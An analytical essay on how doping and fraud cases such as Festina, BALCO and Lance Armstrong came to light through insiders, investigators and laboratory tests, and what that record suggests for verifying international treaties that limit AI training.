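# How doping and fraud come to light: insiders and investigators compared with technical tests, and what this means for monitoring AI treaties

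## The question and the terms needed to answer it

To catch cheats, laboratories test athletes' urine and blood for drugs, government agencies measure car emissions, and auditors examine company accounts. In many of the best-known doping and fraud cases of the past thirty years, the cheats passed these official checks, sometimes for a decade, until a colleague talked or an outsider investigated. The cyclist Lance Armstrong went through about two hundred drug tests and lost his seven Tour de France titles only after former teammates testified against him. Theranos, an American company that sold unreliable blood tests, held a federal laboratory certificate when its employees began talking to a reporter and regulators.

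Governments may one day sign treaties that limit AI development, and some designs for such treaties depend heavily on meters, sensors and logs in data centres. If technical tests so often missed doping and fraud, these instruments might miss a secret AI project too.

### What an AI treaty might restrict

Developers train the most capable AI systems by running calculations for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling. The simplest kind of treaty would require countries to disclose these training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, gives an example in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and neither would carry out an undeclared run above that threshold.

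Other proposals go further. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would gather large stocks of AI chips into monitored sites, track newly made chips and prohibit some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that progress would continue under a treaty that limited only chips, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips.

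*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring of such a treaty into two jobs. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared sites, the facilities a government has reported to them, do only what the government claims, and that no undeclared sites exist. For declared sites, they could compare chip logs, network traffic and power use with the declaration. Undeclared sites would have no inspectors' meters, so finding one would take satellite images, chip sales records, intelligence work or information from someone who works there.

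Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent 2024 models, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.) Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Anti-doping officials are in a similar position. They can demand samples from athletes who have agreed to their rules, they know roughly which substances to look for, and they have to worry about what happens when nobody is testing.

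### Three ways to read the record

Baker and colleagues want AI treaties to use human and technical monitoring methods side by side. They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, while they call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement. The catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. These assessments give some support to one inference from the famous cases, that people catch cheats and instruments do not, so a treaty should rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence instead of technical monitoring. But Baker and colleagues do not go that far, and they list "unclear effectiveness" as a weakness of every human method they consider.

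Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose nearly the opposite design. They analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that standing international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as the backstop. However, their data cover the provisions that negotiators wrote and don't show which of them ever caught anyone.

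A rival reading of the doping and fraud record is that the famous cases are a skewed sample. Scandals become famous partly because the ordinary checks failed, and cases the checks caught seldom get a book or a film. Laboratories reported 188 positive samples from weightlifters in 2019, and officials had imposed sanctions over 137 of them by the end of January 2021, according to the *2019 Anti-Doping Rule Violations (ADRVs) Report* of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the common rules for Olympic sport. Few people outside weightlifting could name any of those athletes. If most cheats are caught this way, a list of scandals will make tests look much less effective than they are.

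Another possibility is that tests and human sources do different jobs and neither could replace the other. WADA takes this view. In a comment to its *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, it calls testing an integral part of anti-doping work but adds that "Testing alone is not sufficient" to detect and prove every kind of violation. Anti-doping organisations therefore also have to develop intelligence and investigation work. Until now one WADA standard has covered both testing and investigations; the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains the split into two.

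### How a doping test works

Athletes accept the anti-doping rules as a condition of taking part in their sport. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets an anti-doping organisation with authority over an athlete demand a sample at any time and in any place. An official notifies the athlete, and someone stays with the athlete until the procedure ends. The athlete gives urine or blood in two portions, the A sample and the B sample. An accredited laboratory analyses the A sample and stores the B sample securely.

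If the laboratory finds a prohibited substance or its marker, it reports an adverse analytical finding, commonly called a positive test. The athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample. If this analysis confirms the result, it proves the violation, and nobody has to show that the athlete meant to dope. Intent and fault affect only the penalty.

Some positives never lead to a sanction, because officials drop the case or a hearing panel clears the athlete. Officials check whether the athlete had a medical exemption and whether the laboratory made an error that could have caused the result. A contested case goes to a hearing panel, which has to reach "comfortable satisfaction" that the athlete broke the rules. This standard is stricter than the balance of probability and looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2019, laboratories reported 2,701 positives from 278,047 samples, or about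 1%. By the end of January 2021, 1,537 of these had led to a sanction. Officials had dropped 297 for medical reasons and 274 for other reasons, panels had cleared the athlete in 49, and 544 were still open.

A drug leaves traces in the body for a limited period, the detection window, and a sample taken outside that window tests negative. The window can be fairly long. *Quantification of the Carboxylated LGD‐4033 Long‐Term Metabolite* describes an experiment in which volunteers took an experimental muscle-building drug on five consecutive days. At 50 micrograms a day, laboratory staff could find its trace for up to 840 hours (five weeks) after the first dose. At 1 microgram a day, the limit was 264 hours (eleven days).

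So a cheat can shorten the window by taking less. Athletes did this with EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, once laboratories had a test for it. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* cites an experiment in which ten athletes injected small doses twice a week for eight weeks, and all ten escaped detection. (The researchers took no samples after the injections stopped, and later blood values might have given some of the ten away.)

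Night hours make the problem worse because, under the Code, testers should have "serious and specific suspicion" before testing anyone between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the athlete has agreed to a test at that time. That suspicion has to come from earlier data or a tip.

### Violations without a positive sample

WADA calls a violation that rests on a positive sample an analytical violation. The Code lists ten other kinds, called non-analytical violations, which include using or possessing a prohibited substance, refusing a test, tampering, trafficking, complicity, and retaliation against people who report doping. Officials can prove these by "any reliable means," such as a confession, a teammate's testimony, documents, or patterns in a long series of blood values, but not by lie-detector results.

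In 2019 officials confirmed 377 non-analytical violations alongside the 1,537 analytical ones, so about four in five rested on a positive sample. That is decent evidence that the famous cases are unusual. But the figures don't show how officials came to suspect the athlete. A case still counts as analytical if someone told officials whom to test. An athlete who runs away from a doping control officer counts as non-analytical, even though no informant was involved.

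The count also covers only athletes who got caught, and surveys suggest that these are a small share of those who dope. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports a study by Ulrich and colleagues at the 2011 World Athletics Championships, which used a questioning method that hides each individual's answer. The study estimated that 43.6% of the athletes had doped in the past year, while 0.5% of the official tests at the event were positive.

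That estimate is relatively high. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 studies of this type and put doping in the past year between 8.7% and 15.5%, depending on the group. Even the lower figure is far above the roughly 1% of samples that test positive, though the two are not strictly comparable because one counts people over a year and the other counts samples.

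### Leads, proof and the other tasks of detection

The 2019 figures are hard to interpret because "catching a cheat" covers several tasks, and a method may be good at one and poor at another. A few definitions distinguish these tasks.

A *technical test* is a measurement used to detect a trace of the violation itself, such as a urine analysis, an emissions reading or a power meter on a data centre. An *insider* knows of a violation because they took part in it or worked alongside those who did. An *investigator* is an outsider who gathers evidence by questioning, searching, watching or reading records. Police officers, regulators, journalists and intelligence agencies are investigators. So are short sellers, investors who profit if a company's share price falls and therefore gain from exposing fraud. An investigator can also use a technical test, as when an engineer independently measures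 a car's exhaust on the open road.

The *first lead* is the first information someone acted on that pointed to a particular violator or scheme. If a team masseur writes to a federation and the federation does not act, the letter is an insider report but not the first lead. *Proof* is the evidence an authority used to establish the violation. The same evidence can be both, as when a routine sample from an athlete nobody suspected comes back positive, but the first lead and the proof often come from different people, years apart.

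Besides providing leads and proof, a detection system should deter cheating. Deterrence is the hardest of these tasks to observe, because it succeeds when people don't dope. One attempt to observe it involves the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of blood and urine values that sports bodies introduced in 2009. Experts compare each athlete's values with that athlete's earlier ones and look for the effects of doping. According to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*, the passport has helped identify more than 180 violations and has deterred athletes, as shown by a "putative" reduction in the scale of doping. The cautious wording is fair, but a putative reduction is weak evidence of deterrence.

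The remaining task is to limit how much a cheat can gain. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes a clear example. Before laboratories could detect EPO reliably, the international skiing and cycling federations barred athletes from starting if their haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, was above 50%. Officials excluded the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia under this rule just before the race ended. A high reading did not prove that an athlete had doped, and a careful doper could stay at 49%, but the rule limited how far anyone could raise their haematocrit and still compete.

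Ceilings of this sort can leave a lot of room to cheat. In an experiment that *Altitude and Erythropoietin* cites, small doses of EPO raised total haemoglobin in the body by up to 10%, and a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level. A limit on computing in an AI treaty might work in the same way. A government that cheated would have to keep its project small enough to hide, which would limit what the project could achieve even if no inspector found it. How much it would do so depends on how far researchers can get with few chips, which is why Scher's figure of eight H100-equivalents matters.

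With these distinctions, we can ask the same three questions about every case, from the 1998 cycling scandal to the smuggling of AI chips. Who gave the first lead? What proved the violation? What, if anything, did the technical tests contribute?

A separate question is which legal powers, if any, were needed to uncover each case. Anti-doping officials can demand urine and ask an athlete to account for missed tests, but they depend on the police or customs to search a hotel room or a team car. WADA's standard therefore lists law enforcement among the sources that anti-doping organisations should use. An AI inspectorate would have only the powers that governments granted it, so it matters whether a case depended on a search warrant, a subpoena or a phone call to a journalist.

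The last question is how many years passed between the first insider report and an official finding. In sport, an athlete can still lose a title after a finding that comes ten years late. Under an AI treaty, the delay could do much more harm. Daley points out that if a regime detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the finished model, it provides information but no warning.

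## Festina and BALCO: a border search and a syringe sent to a laboratory

On 8 July 1998, three days before the start of the Tour de France, customs officers near Lille, close to the Belgian border, stopped a car belonging to the Festina cycling team. The driver, Willy Voet, was one of the team's soigneurs, the staff who massage the riders, prepare their meals and carry their luggage. Hacke, who covered cycling for *Der Spiegel*, writes in *From Festina to Team Telekom/Team T-Mobile* (2011) that a good soigneur also knew how to get drugs to the riders. Voet had set out the previous day with 234 doses of EPO, 24 vials of growth hormone and testosterone, and 60 capsules of a blood thinner. Sports Illustrated's *Drug Pedaling* (1999) reports that he had kept the drugs in his refrigerator at home for a month.

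Accounts differ on why the officers picked his car. Hacke writes that they were simply doing their job, while Rouleur's *Festina ’98* says they were acting on a tip-off. If there was a tip, the first lead may have come from an insider. Daniel Delegove, the judge who presided over the Festina trial, testified to a French Senate inquiry into the effectiveness of the fight against doping (*Commission d’enquête sur l’efficacité de la lutte contre le dopage*, 2013). He said that a check had set off the investigation, and contrasted this with cases that start when someone informs on a cheat. His account makes a routine stop somewhat more likely, though a judge might never hear of a confidential tip.

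In March 1998, customs officers at Reims found 104 doses of EPO in a vehicle belonging to another team, TVM, but prosecutors there took no action at the time, according to the Mail & Guardian. They opened an investigation into TVM only on 24 July, when the Festina affair was already front-page news. The Reims find was therefore not a first lead as defined earlier, because nobody acted on it for four months.

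### What the search set off

Police searched Festina's headquarters and found a document that set out drug programmes for the riders. The Tour started in Ireland that year, so the police waited until it reached France, and on 15 July they arrested the team's manager, Bruno Roussel, and its doctor, Eric Rijckaert. Roussel confessed to organised doping and the race director expelled the team. On 23 July police took nine Festina riders into custody, and a hospital took blood, hair and urine samples from them. Five of the nine had confessed by the next day. Voet explained to the police how the team's system worked, and his confession became the basis of the court case.

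The police then searched other teams' hotels. Riders went on strike over their treatment, several teams withdrew, and only 96 of the 189 starters reached Paris. Richard Virenque, Festina's leader, denied doping for 839 days and then admitted it in court in October 2000. The court gave Voet a ten-month suspended sentence and Roussel a one-year suspended sentence. It cleared Virenque of inciting others to dope. French criminal law targeted the people who supplied drugs, so his own use was a matter for the cycling federations, and the Swiss federation banned him for nine months.

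Delegove told the senators that the case could not have begun without the find in Voet's car. French police may not search someone's room or take samples from them merely because everyone in the sport suspects doping. Senator Alain Néri recalled at the same hearing that legislators had asked in 1989 for powers to search cars and hotels in doping cases and had not got them. Customs officers routinely inspect goods in transit, and what they found gave the police grounds for the rest of the investigation. Even then, Delegove said, another team, ONCE, escaped the checks by fleeing through the mountains.

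### Why the race's tests found nothing

Officials tested riders throughout the 1998 Tour, and according to Hacke every test was negative. Laboratories could not yet test for EPO, the most important drug in Voet's car, which helps explain the results. The human body makes its own EPO, so a laboratory has to show that some of the hormone in an athlete's urine is synthetic, and in 1998 sport had no approved method for doing so.

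Françoise Lasne, a scientist at the French anti-doping laboratory, developed that method, and the French Senate published her explanation of it. Technicians separate the EPO in a urine sample into a series of glowing bands. Natural and synthetic EPO produce bands in different positions and of different brightness, so the pattern shows which kind is present. Shortly before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, the International Olympic Committee approved a numerical version, in which a sample was positive if 80% or more of the light came from one particular group of bands. Cycling adopted the test in 2001.

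Cycling's officials knew about the EPO problem long before they had a test for it. Delegove read the senators a letter from September 1993 in which the sport's world federation, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), described cycling as in ferment since EPO arrived. Delegove estimated that over the following years the authorities spent about a tenth as much on fighting doping as the cheats spent on doping, and that Festina alone spent the equivalent of 400,000 euros between 1993 and 1999.

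The UCI did have the 50% ceiling on haematocrit described in the previous section. Delegove was scathing about it, because the UCI treated a rider above the limit as unfit for work and not as a doper. He quoted Léon Schattenberg, a doctor who headed the UCI's safety commission, as saying in 1997 that the sport had achieved "a management of EPO". Voet told the court that he never let a rider's haematocrit exceed 54%, and that other teams let theirs rise as high as 64%. Erwann Menthéour, a rider on another team, later wrote that a soigneur had given him a glucose infusion an hour before a blood check in 1997 to try to get his reading under the limit. The infusion failed, so the ceiling did catch some riders who exceeded it.

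The Festina case also included laboratory evidence. In November 1998 experts reported synthetic EPO in the samples of eight of the nine riders whom police had taken to hospital, and the ninth had already admitted using it. The experts were working for a criminal investigation, on samples that police had obtained after Voet's arrest. Their results strengthened the proof against riders already under suspicion, most of whom had confessed by then.

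### The retests and the names

When Lasne and colleagues published their method in 2000, they reported that all 14 leftover urine samples they had tested from the 1998 Tour were positive. In 2004 and 2005 the laboratory analysed all the remaining samples from the 1998 and 1999 races to compare three ways of reading the bands. Judged by eye, 44 of the 60 samples from 1998 were positive, nine were negative, and seven had too little readable EPO left after six years in storage.

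At this point the laboratory had sample numbers but no names. The senators obtained 103 of the 1998 race's doping control forms from the sports ministry, matched them with the results and published both in July 2013. The 44 positive samples came from 33 riders, including the first three finishers, Marco Pantani, Jan Ullrich and Bobby Julich. Cycling Weekly's *Marco Pantani and Jan Ullrich's 1998 Tour de France samples positive* named only 18 riders on the day of publication. The counts differ partly because the bands can be read more or less strictly. To allow for measurement error, the numerical method left samples that scored between 80% and 85% unclassified, and some samples held too little urine for a second analysis.

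The tested riders were not a random sample, so the results do not show that three-quarters of the field was on EPO. Ullrich alone supplied five of the positives and Pantani four. The negatives are not reliable either. Two samples that George Hincapie, an American rider, gave during the race came back negative from a much better test years later, but he has confessed under oath to using EPO during it.

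Nobody lost a result or served a ban because of the list. The senators wrote that no sanction was possible, since the data came from a scientific study and were 15 years old. By 2013 French law and the World Anti-Doping Code allowed disciplinary action for only eight years after a sample was taken. The UCI and the professional riders' association opposed publication. The committee went ahead because it hoped that the names would encourage riders to talk about the past, and a few did. (The same lists covered the 1999 Tour and included samples from Lance Armstrong, whose case is the subject of the next section.)

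### What changed after Festina

According to the French Senate, governments became seriously involved in anti-doping after the Festina affair, first in France and then internationally. Marie-George Buffet, the French sports minister at the time of the affair, told the committee that she and her German and Italian counterparts had pushed for a world agency, which others dismissed as utopian, and that the United States was among the obstacles. Their effort led to the World Anti-Doping Agency, in which governments sit alongside sports organisations. The international athletics federation, the IAAF, wrote the agency's Code into its rules on 1 March 2004.

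But Jean-Paul Garcia, head of the French customs service's intelligence and investigations directorate, told the senators that the Festina case had done some harm to his service, which had opened it. Since then, he said, customs officers had been under instructions to make no checks at all on the Tour. Once, when officers at the Swiss border chatted with a radio crew as the race passed, a complaint came from the highest level of the state. The instructions were never written down, and Garcia did not claim that they were repeated every year, but he thought officers remembered them. So customs stopped making checks on the Tour even though it still had the legal power to make them.

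Even good insider information could fail without a seizure to back it up. After the Festina affair, two of Hacke's colleagues at *Der Spiegel* investigated Team Telekom, the German team that had won the Tour in 1996 and 1997, and concluded that it was doping as systematically as Festina. Telekom sued, and the magazine lost after its two main witnesses refused to repeat their statements in court and riders and officials signed affidavits denying the allegations. The truth came out in 2007, when Jef D'Hont, a former Telekom soigneur, published a book about the team and several riders confessed within weeks. The reporters had been right in 1999, but they had no power to search a car or make anyone testify.

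The new EPO test changed what riders took. Steven de Jongh, a TVM rider in 1998, later said he had used EPO a few times and stopped when cycling introduced the test in 2001. Confessed dopers have an interest in claiming they stopped early, so this is weak evidence of deterrence. The evidence that the test shifted doping to other methods is better. Hacke describes riders who could afford it turning to the Spanish doctor Eufemiano Fuentes, who drew their blood and later reinfused it, a method the EPO test could not detect. Erik Zabel, a Telekom sprinter, said he replaced EPO with this kind of blood doping in 2003. A search exposed this scheme too, when Spanish police raided Fuentes's premises in 2006 and found bags of blood from more than 50 cyclists.

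### BALCO: how a syringe became a test

The other early case that shaped anti-doping began with a chemical and involved the Bay Area Laboratory Cooperative (BALCO), a California company run by Victor Conte. BALCO supplied athletes in track and field, baseball and American football with drugs that routine tests could not detect or could detect only with difficulty. Its best-known product was a steroid that users called "the Clear".

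Laboratories mostly test for steroids they already know. Chemists who want to avoid detection can therefore search old research for steroids that a company once made and tested on animals or patients but never sold. According to the University of Bristol's *THG*, the name "the Clear" originally referred to one of these drugs, norbolethone. Because norbolethone was in the scientific literature, a laboratory could still identify it. Don Catlin, who directed the Olympic testing laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, did so in 2002 in the urine of an American cyclist, Tammy Thomas. His team could confirm the finding by comparing it with a reference sample.

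Tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG, was harder to detect because nobody had ever made it before. According to testimony in a later hearing, it also breaks down on contact with the chemicals that laboratories routinely used to prepare urine for testing, so the preparation destroyed the evidence. An athlete could take a few drops under the tongue and still pass the test.

In 2003 a track and field coach sent the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) a syringe containing some of the drug. BSCG, a company that tests and certifies products for banned substances, identifies the coach as Trevor Graham. USADA passed the syringe to Catlin's laboratory, where chemists worked out the structure of the unknown molecule, then checked their result by making the molecule themselves and comparing it with the sample. With this reference substance, they could develop a method that detected THG in urine without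 destroying the THG.

USADA could now retest urine samples that had passed the ordinary tests, including some from that summer's American championships. Catlin reportedly examined about twenty samples that were positive for THG. They included samples from the American hammer throwers John McEwen and Melissa Price. The British sprinter Dwain Chambers also tested positive.

In both the BALCO case and the 1998 Tour, scientists applied a new test to old urine and found a drug that the first test had missed. The THG results came within months, soon enough for athletes to lose titles and serve bans. The EPO results came after six years and were published after 15. An insider explains much of the difference, because testers did not know THG existed until a coach gave them some, whereas sports authorities had known about EPO for a decade and needed a scientific advance to detect it.

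Graham's syringe was also more useful than an accusation would have been. A coach who accuses a rival's athletes may be lying, mistaken or settling a score, so an anti-doping agency would have to judge his credibility before acting. Catlin's chemists did not have to trust Graham, because they could analyze the contents of the syringe themselves. Once they had a test for the drug, they could use it on any athlete's stored urine, including that of athletes Graham did not suspect.

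### The federal raid

Meanwhile, federal agents were conducting a separate criminal investigation of BALCO. One of them was Jeff Novitzky of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, who later took part in the Armstrong inquiry. On 3 September 2003 about two dozen federal agents searched BALCO's premises with warrants. They took samples of the Clear and hundreds of documents, and they interviewed Conte, who named fifteen track and field athletes as clients, as well as baseball and American football players. The government later used subpoenas to obtain emails and other records. Conte pleaded guilty to several charges and received four months in prison and four months of home confinement.

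These details come from *United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) v. M* (2005), the ruling by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal, in the case of Tim Montgomery. USADA could not have carried out such a search itself. It received the BALCO documents from the US Senate, which had obtained them from the criminal case. None of the evidence it used came from the grand jury, the closed hearing at which prosecutors question witnesses before bringing charges.

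Relying on a criminal case made it harder to secure witnesses. Conte refused to testify before the sports tribunal until his own trial was over, and it was uncertain whether Novitzky would be available. USADA therefore asked the arbitrators to postpone the hearing, but they refused because further delay would have been unfair to Montgomery. Novitzky eventually testified, but Conte did not.

### Tim Montgomery: a ban without a positive test

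Montgomery, an Olympic gold medallist who had set a 100 metres world record of 9.78 seconds in Paris in 2002, had never tested positive. The evidence in his case included urine results from 56 occasions between 1999 and 2004, some reported by Olympic-accredited laboratories and some by BALCO, which also had its clients' urine analysed.

USADA charged Montgomery in June 2004 and eventually put forward seven kinds of evidence. Some came from documents in the BALCO files and from Conte's statements. Some was technical but fell short of a positive test, such as a blood result from a Mexican laboratory that seemed to show his testosterone doubling within a day, and swings in his natural steroid levels that a course of steroids could cause. Montgomery's lawyers and expert witnesses disputed all of it, and the arbitrators decided they did not need to resolve those disputes.

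The arbitrators relied instead on Kelli White, an American sprinter who had admitted to doping with BALCO's help and accepted a two-year ban. White testified about a conversation with Montgomery at a competition in Portugal in March 2001. He asked her whether the Clear made her calves tight, and she said that it did. He then telephoned someone, whom she believed to be Conte, and said that her calves were tight "too". The arbitrators found her truthful and held that this exchange was an admission, which was enough by itself to prove the offence.

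In December 2005 they banned him for two years, backdated to June, and annulled all his results from 31 March 2001, including the world record. They gave Chryste Gaines, another American sprinter, a ban of the same length. According to China Daily (2005), they annulled her results only from 30 November 2003 because they dated each athlete's doping from the day that athlete admitted it to White.

Reuters' *Montgomery latest culprit of BALCO scandal* (2005) reported that Montgomery's lawyer, Howard Jacobs, objected that the whole decision rested on a supposed admission and that "there really was no admission". The objection has some force, because a remark about tight calves, recalled four years later by a witness who had promised to help USADA, is weak evidence for ending a career. Testimony can also be false. In 2013 a French senator opposed going beyond drug tests in doping cases because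 invented accusations could be used to damage an athlete, and Buffet, despite her campaigning, said she would rather stick with testing.

On the other side, Jacobs and his colleagues had cross-examined White about her motives and her own history of concealment without shaking her account, and Montgomery could have contradicted her but chose not to testify. The arbitrators also refused to accept weaker proof in cases without a sample. Montgomery's side wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in the IAAF's rules until March 2004, while USADA argued for a less strict one. The arbitrators replied that an accusation this serious needed such strong evidence that the choice of standard made little practical difference. They added that USADA's other evidence might well have proved the case, though they had not needed to examine it. I think the decision was reasonable on the evidence, but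 it depended almost entirely on White's credibility.

Montgomery's ban was one of the first without a positive test. It is often remembered as the very first, but the arbitrators cited an earlier decision against Michelle Collins, another American athlete in the BALCO affair. The ruling was important because of its authority. The IAAF and its president, Lamine Diack, welcomed it as a landmark, with reason, since the arbitrators had written that sports bodies should pursue such cases "using any available method of investigation".

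### Marion Jones: a false statement

The THG test also never caught BALCO's most famous client, Marion Jones, and no drug test ever led to a sanction against her. Jones, Montgomery's former partner, had won three gold and two bronze medals at the 2000 Sydney Olympics. When federal agents asked her about the Clear in 2003, she denied having taken it. Lying to federal agents about a matter under investigation is a crime in the United States, and in 2007 she pleaded guilty to it. She admitted having used THG, and the Olympic committee and the IAAF took back her medals, seven years after she won them.

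Jones had publicly denied doping for years at little risk. Denying it to the agents who questioned her was riskier, because lying to investigators was a crime and these agents had already searched BALCO, read its records and spoken to the man who ran it. A law against lying to investigators puts pressure on a suspect only if they can show that the answer was false.

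## Lance Armstrong: about two hundred tests and the testimony of teammates

Lance Armstrong, an American cyclist, finished first in the Tour de France every year from 1999 to 2005. The US Postal Service sponsored his team for the first six of those wins. Like Marion Jones, he denied doping for years, and his favourite argument was that he had never failed a test. USADA banned him for life in August 2012 and annulled all his results since August 1998. *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*, published that October, presents the evidence. Most of the evidence comes from people who raced or worked with him, but the document also covers his tests in detail.

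### How many tests there were

In 2005 Armstrong's lawyer said on television that his client had passed more than 300 drug tests. By Armstrong's second retirement a few years later, his lawyers were claiming 500 to 600. USADA had tested him fewer than 60 times, and the UCI put its total at about 215. Even if no test was counted twice, that makes at most about 275, plus any tests by other agencies. When Armstrong sued USADA in 2012, he refused to tell the agency the number of tests.

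USADA also suspected that the UCI had included blood samples taken for health checks and the biological passport in its count of tests. Laboratories measured the red cells in those samples but did not look for EPO, testosterone or cortisone. Two hundred is therefore a reasonable round number for the tests that could have found a drug.

### What the laboratories found

The claim that he had never tested positive was also false. A laboratory found cortisone in Armstrong's urine from the first two days of the 1999 Tour. Riders could use cortisone, an anti-inflammatory drug that relieves pain, only for a medical reason, and he had no medical authorisation at the time. Emma O'Reilly, his soigneur, was massaging him when he and team officials agreed that the team doctor would backdate a prescription for a saddle-sore cream. She understood that the cortisone had come from an injection a few weeks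 earlier. Armstrong told her, "Now, Emma, you know enough to bring me down."

The UCI accepted the prescription and Armstrong won the race. An independent commission set up by the UCI later concluded that the federation had broken its own rules, as it had for another rider in 1997 (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015, *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale*). An article on verbruggen.ch, the website of Hein Verbruggen, who was UCI president at the time, replies that this was not a case of doping and that the French anti-doping authority had agreed. Armstrong swore in 2006 that the amount was below the threshold for a positive test. The trace in his urine did not show how the cortisone had got there, and O'Reilly's account is better evidence because she heard the team make up the story.

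The next warning came from the 2001 Tour de Suisse, which Armstrong won. Officials took five samples from him, and the Lausanne laboratory tested three of them for EPO. All three were suspicious, which at the time meant a score between 70% and 80% on the scale described in the previous section, just short of a positive. The laboratory therefore reported them as negative. Its director later told USADA that they would have counted as positive under the stricter criteria of 2012.

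Two teammates, Tyler Hamilton and Floyd Landis, testified that Armstrong had told them he tested positive at this race and had the result covered up. Landis recalled him mentioning a financial agreement with the UCI. Marty and colleagues found no positive test to hide. Armstrong did give the UCI $25,000 for anti-doping work, but not until May 2002, and they found no evidence linking the payment to a cover-up. Hamilton and Landis may have reported Armstrong's words accurately, but he may have been boasting. Honest insiders can be wrong when they pass on what someone else told them.

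The suspicious results did not lead the UCI to test Armstrong more. According to INRNG, a cycling blog, officials tested him ten times at the Tour de France that followed, the minimum for a rider with his stage wins and days in the lead. Tests at another race, in 2002, also gave suspicious results.

The strongest laboratory evidence came from the 1999 samples that the French laboratory reanalysed in 2004 and 2005. In August 2005 the newspaper *L'Équipe* matched six of the positive results to Armstrong, using doping forms that the UCI had released with his consent. His samples scored between 88.7% and 100%, above the 85% cut-off. Emile Vrijman, a Dutch lawyer whom the UCI commissioned to investigate, concluded that the results could not prove a violation because the laboratory had not confirmed them on B samples. Marty and colleagues later found that the UCI had deliberately confined his inquiry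 to procedure, and that UCI staff and Armstrong's team had helped draft the report. Vrijman's legal point was correct, but the samples had stayed frozen in a controlled area, and nobody offered a good explanation of how synthetic EPO could have got into them.

USADA also had blood values from Armstrong's comeback. Christopher Gore, an Australian physiologist, examined 38 blood samples for the agency and discarded four for technical reasons. In seven samples from the 2009 and 2010 Tours, the share of reticulocytes, or young red blood cells, was unusually low. A transfusion has this effect because the body makes fewer new cells when it already has plenty. Gore put the chance of the seven values occurring naturally at less than one in a million. INRNG advised caution about such a figure from an expert witness, and the number does depend on the statistical model. It is also the chance of seeing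 these values in a clean rider, not the chance that Armstrong was clean. The blood data still mattered a good deal, because witnesses described his doping only up to 2005. USADA's *Lance Armstrong Receives Lifetime Ban And Disqualification Of Competitive Results* (2012) cites scientific data, and no eyewitness, for the comeback years.

### How the team passed its tests

One of the riders' three main advantages over the testers was advance warning. Jonathan Vaughters, Armstrong's teammate in 1998 and 1999, said the team usually had about an hour's notice of a test. That was enough time, because a saline drip could bring a rider's haematocrit below the UCI's limit in about twenty minutes. Away from races, riders hid from testers or did not answer the door, and Hamilton said the UCI had no out-of-competition testing at the time. In 2010 Armstrong sent the son of Michele Ferrari, his doctor,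 an accurate calendar of his next two months. Six days later he gave USADA one that left out four trips.

Ferrari also told riders to inject EPO into a vein in the evening, so that a morning test would be negative. He advised them to sleep in tents that simulate high altitude, which made their bodies produce more natural EPO. This hid the synthetic EPO because the test measured the proportion between the two.

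Third, no test existed for some methods. When riders heard in 2000 that an EPO test was coming, the team began to draw blood from its best climbers and reinfuse it during the Tour. Laboratories could not detect a transfusion of a rider's own blood, and during Armstrong's winning years they could not detect growth hormone either.

### The arithmetic of "never tested positive"

Armstrong's defence amounted to the claim that a doper could hardly pass hundreds of tests by luck. Suppose each test independently has a chance *p* of exposing a doper. The chance of at least one positive in *n* tests is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 200 tests, a doper has an 87% chance of testing positive at least once if *p* is 1%, and a 33% chance if *p* is 0.2%.

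Two hundred negative tests are fairly good evidence that Armstrong was clean if each test had a 1% chance of catching a doper, but weak evidence if each had a 0.2% chance. Someone who initially put the chance that he was doping at 50% should lower it to about 12% in the first case and about 40% in the second.

Armstrong's tests were not independent, because the same doctor planned his doses, the same staff warned him of tests, and the same laboratory methods missed the same things every time. Repeating a test 200 times doesn't help if it cannot detect a transfusion.

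Suppose, as an invented example, that nine doping programmes in ten beat every test and that each test has a 10% chance of exposing the careless tenth. The average chance per test is still 1%, but after 200 tests only about 10% of dopers will have tested positive, because the extra tests work only against the careless programme. If every programme had a 1% chance of exposure on each test, the figure would be 87%. The results of Armstrong's six samples from 1999 also had a shared cause, since they all passed because there was no EPO test and all failed when a laboratory had one.

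So testers gain more from using a new method or laboratory, or from testing at an unexpected time, than from repeating the usual test. Similarly, if a data centre operator has found a way around a power meter, taking more readings from that meter doesn't help.

### From a hospital room to a newspaper

People close to Armstrong knew about his doping before he had won a single Tour. In October 1996, when he was in an Indiana hospital with cancer, his teammate Frankie Andreu and Andreu's fiancée, Betsy, heard him tell two doctors that he had used EPO, testosterone, growth hormone, steroids and cortisone. Betsy worried that her fiancé was doping too. Three friends later swore that within days she had told them what she heard and asked whether she should go ahead with her December wedding. Their testimony strongly supports her account, because Armstrong claimed she had made it up out of bitterness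 over her husband leaving the team, which happened four years later.

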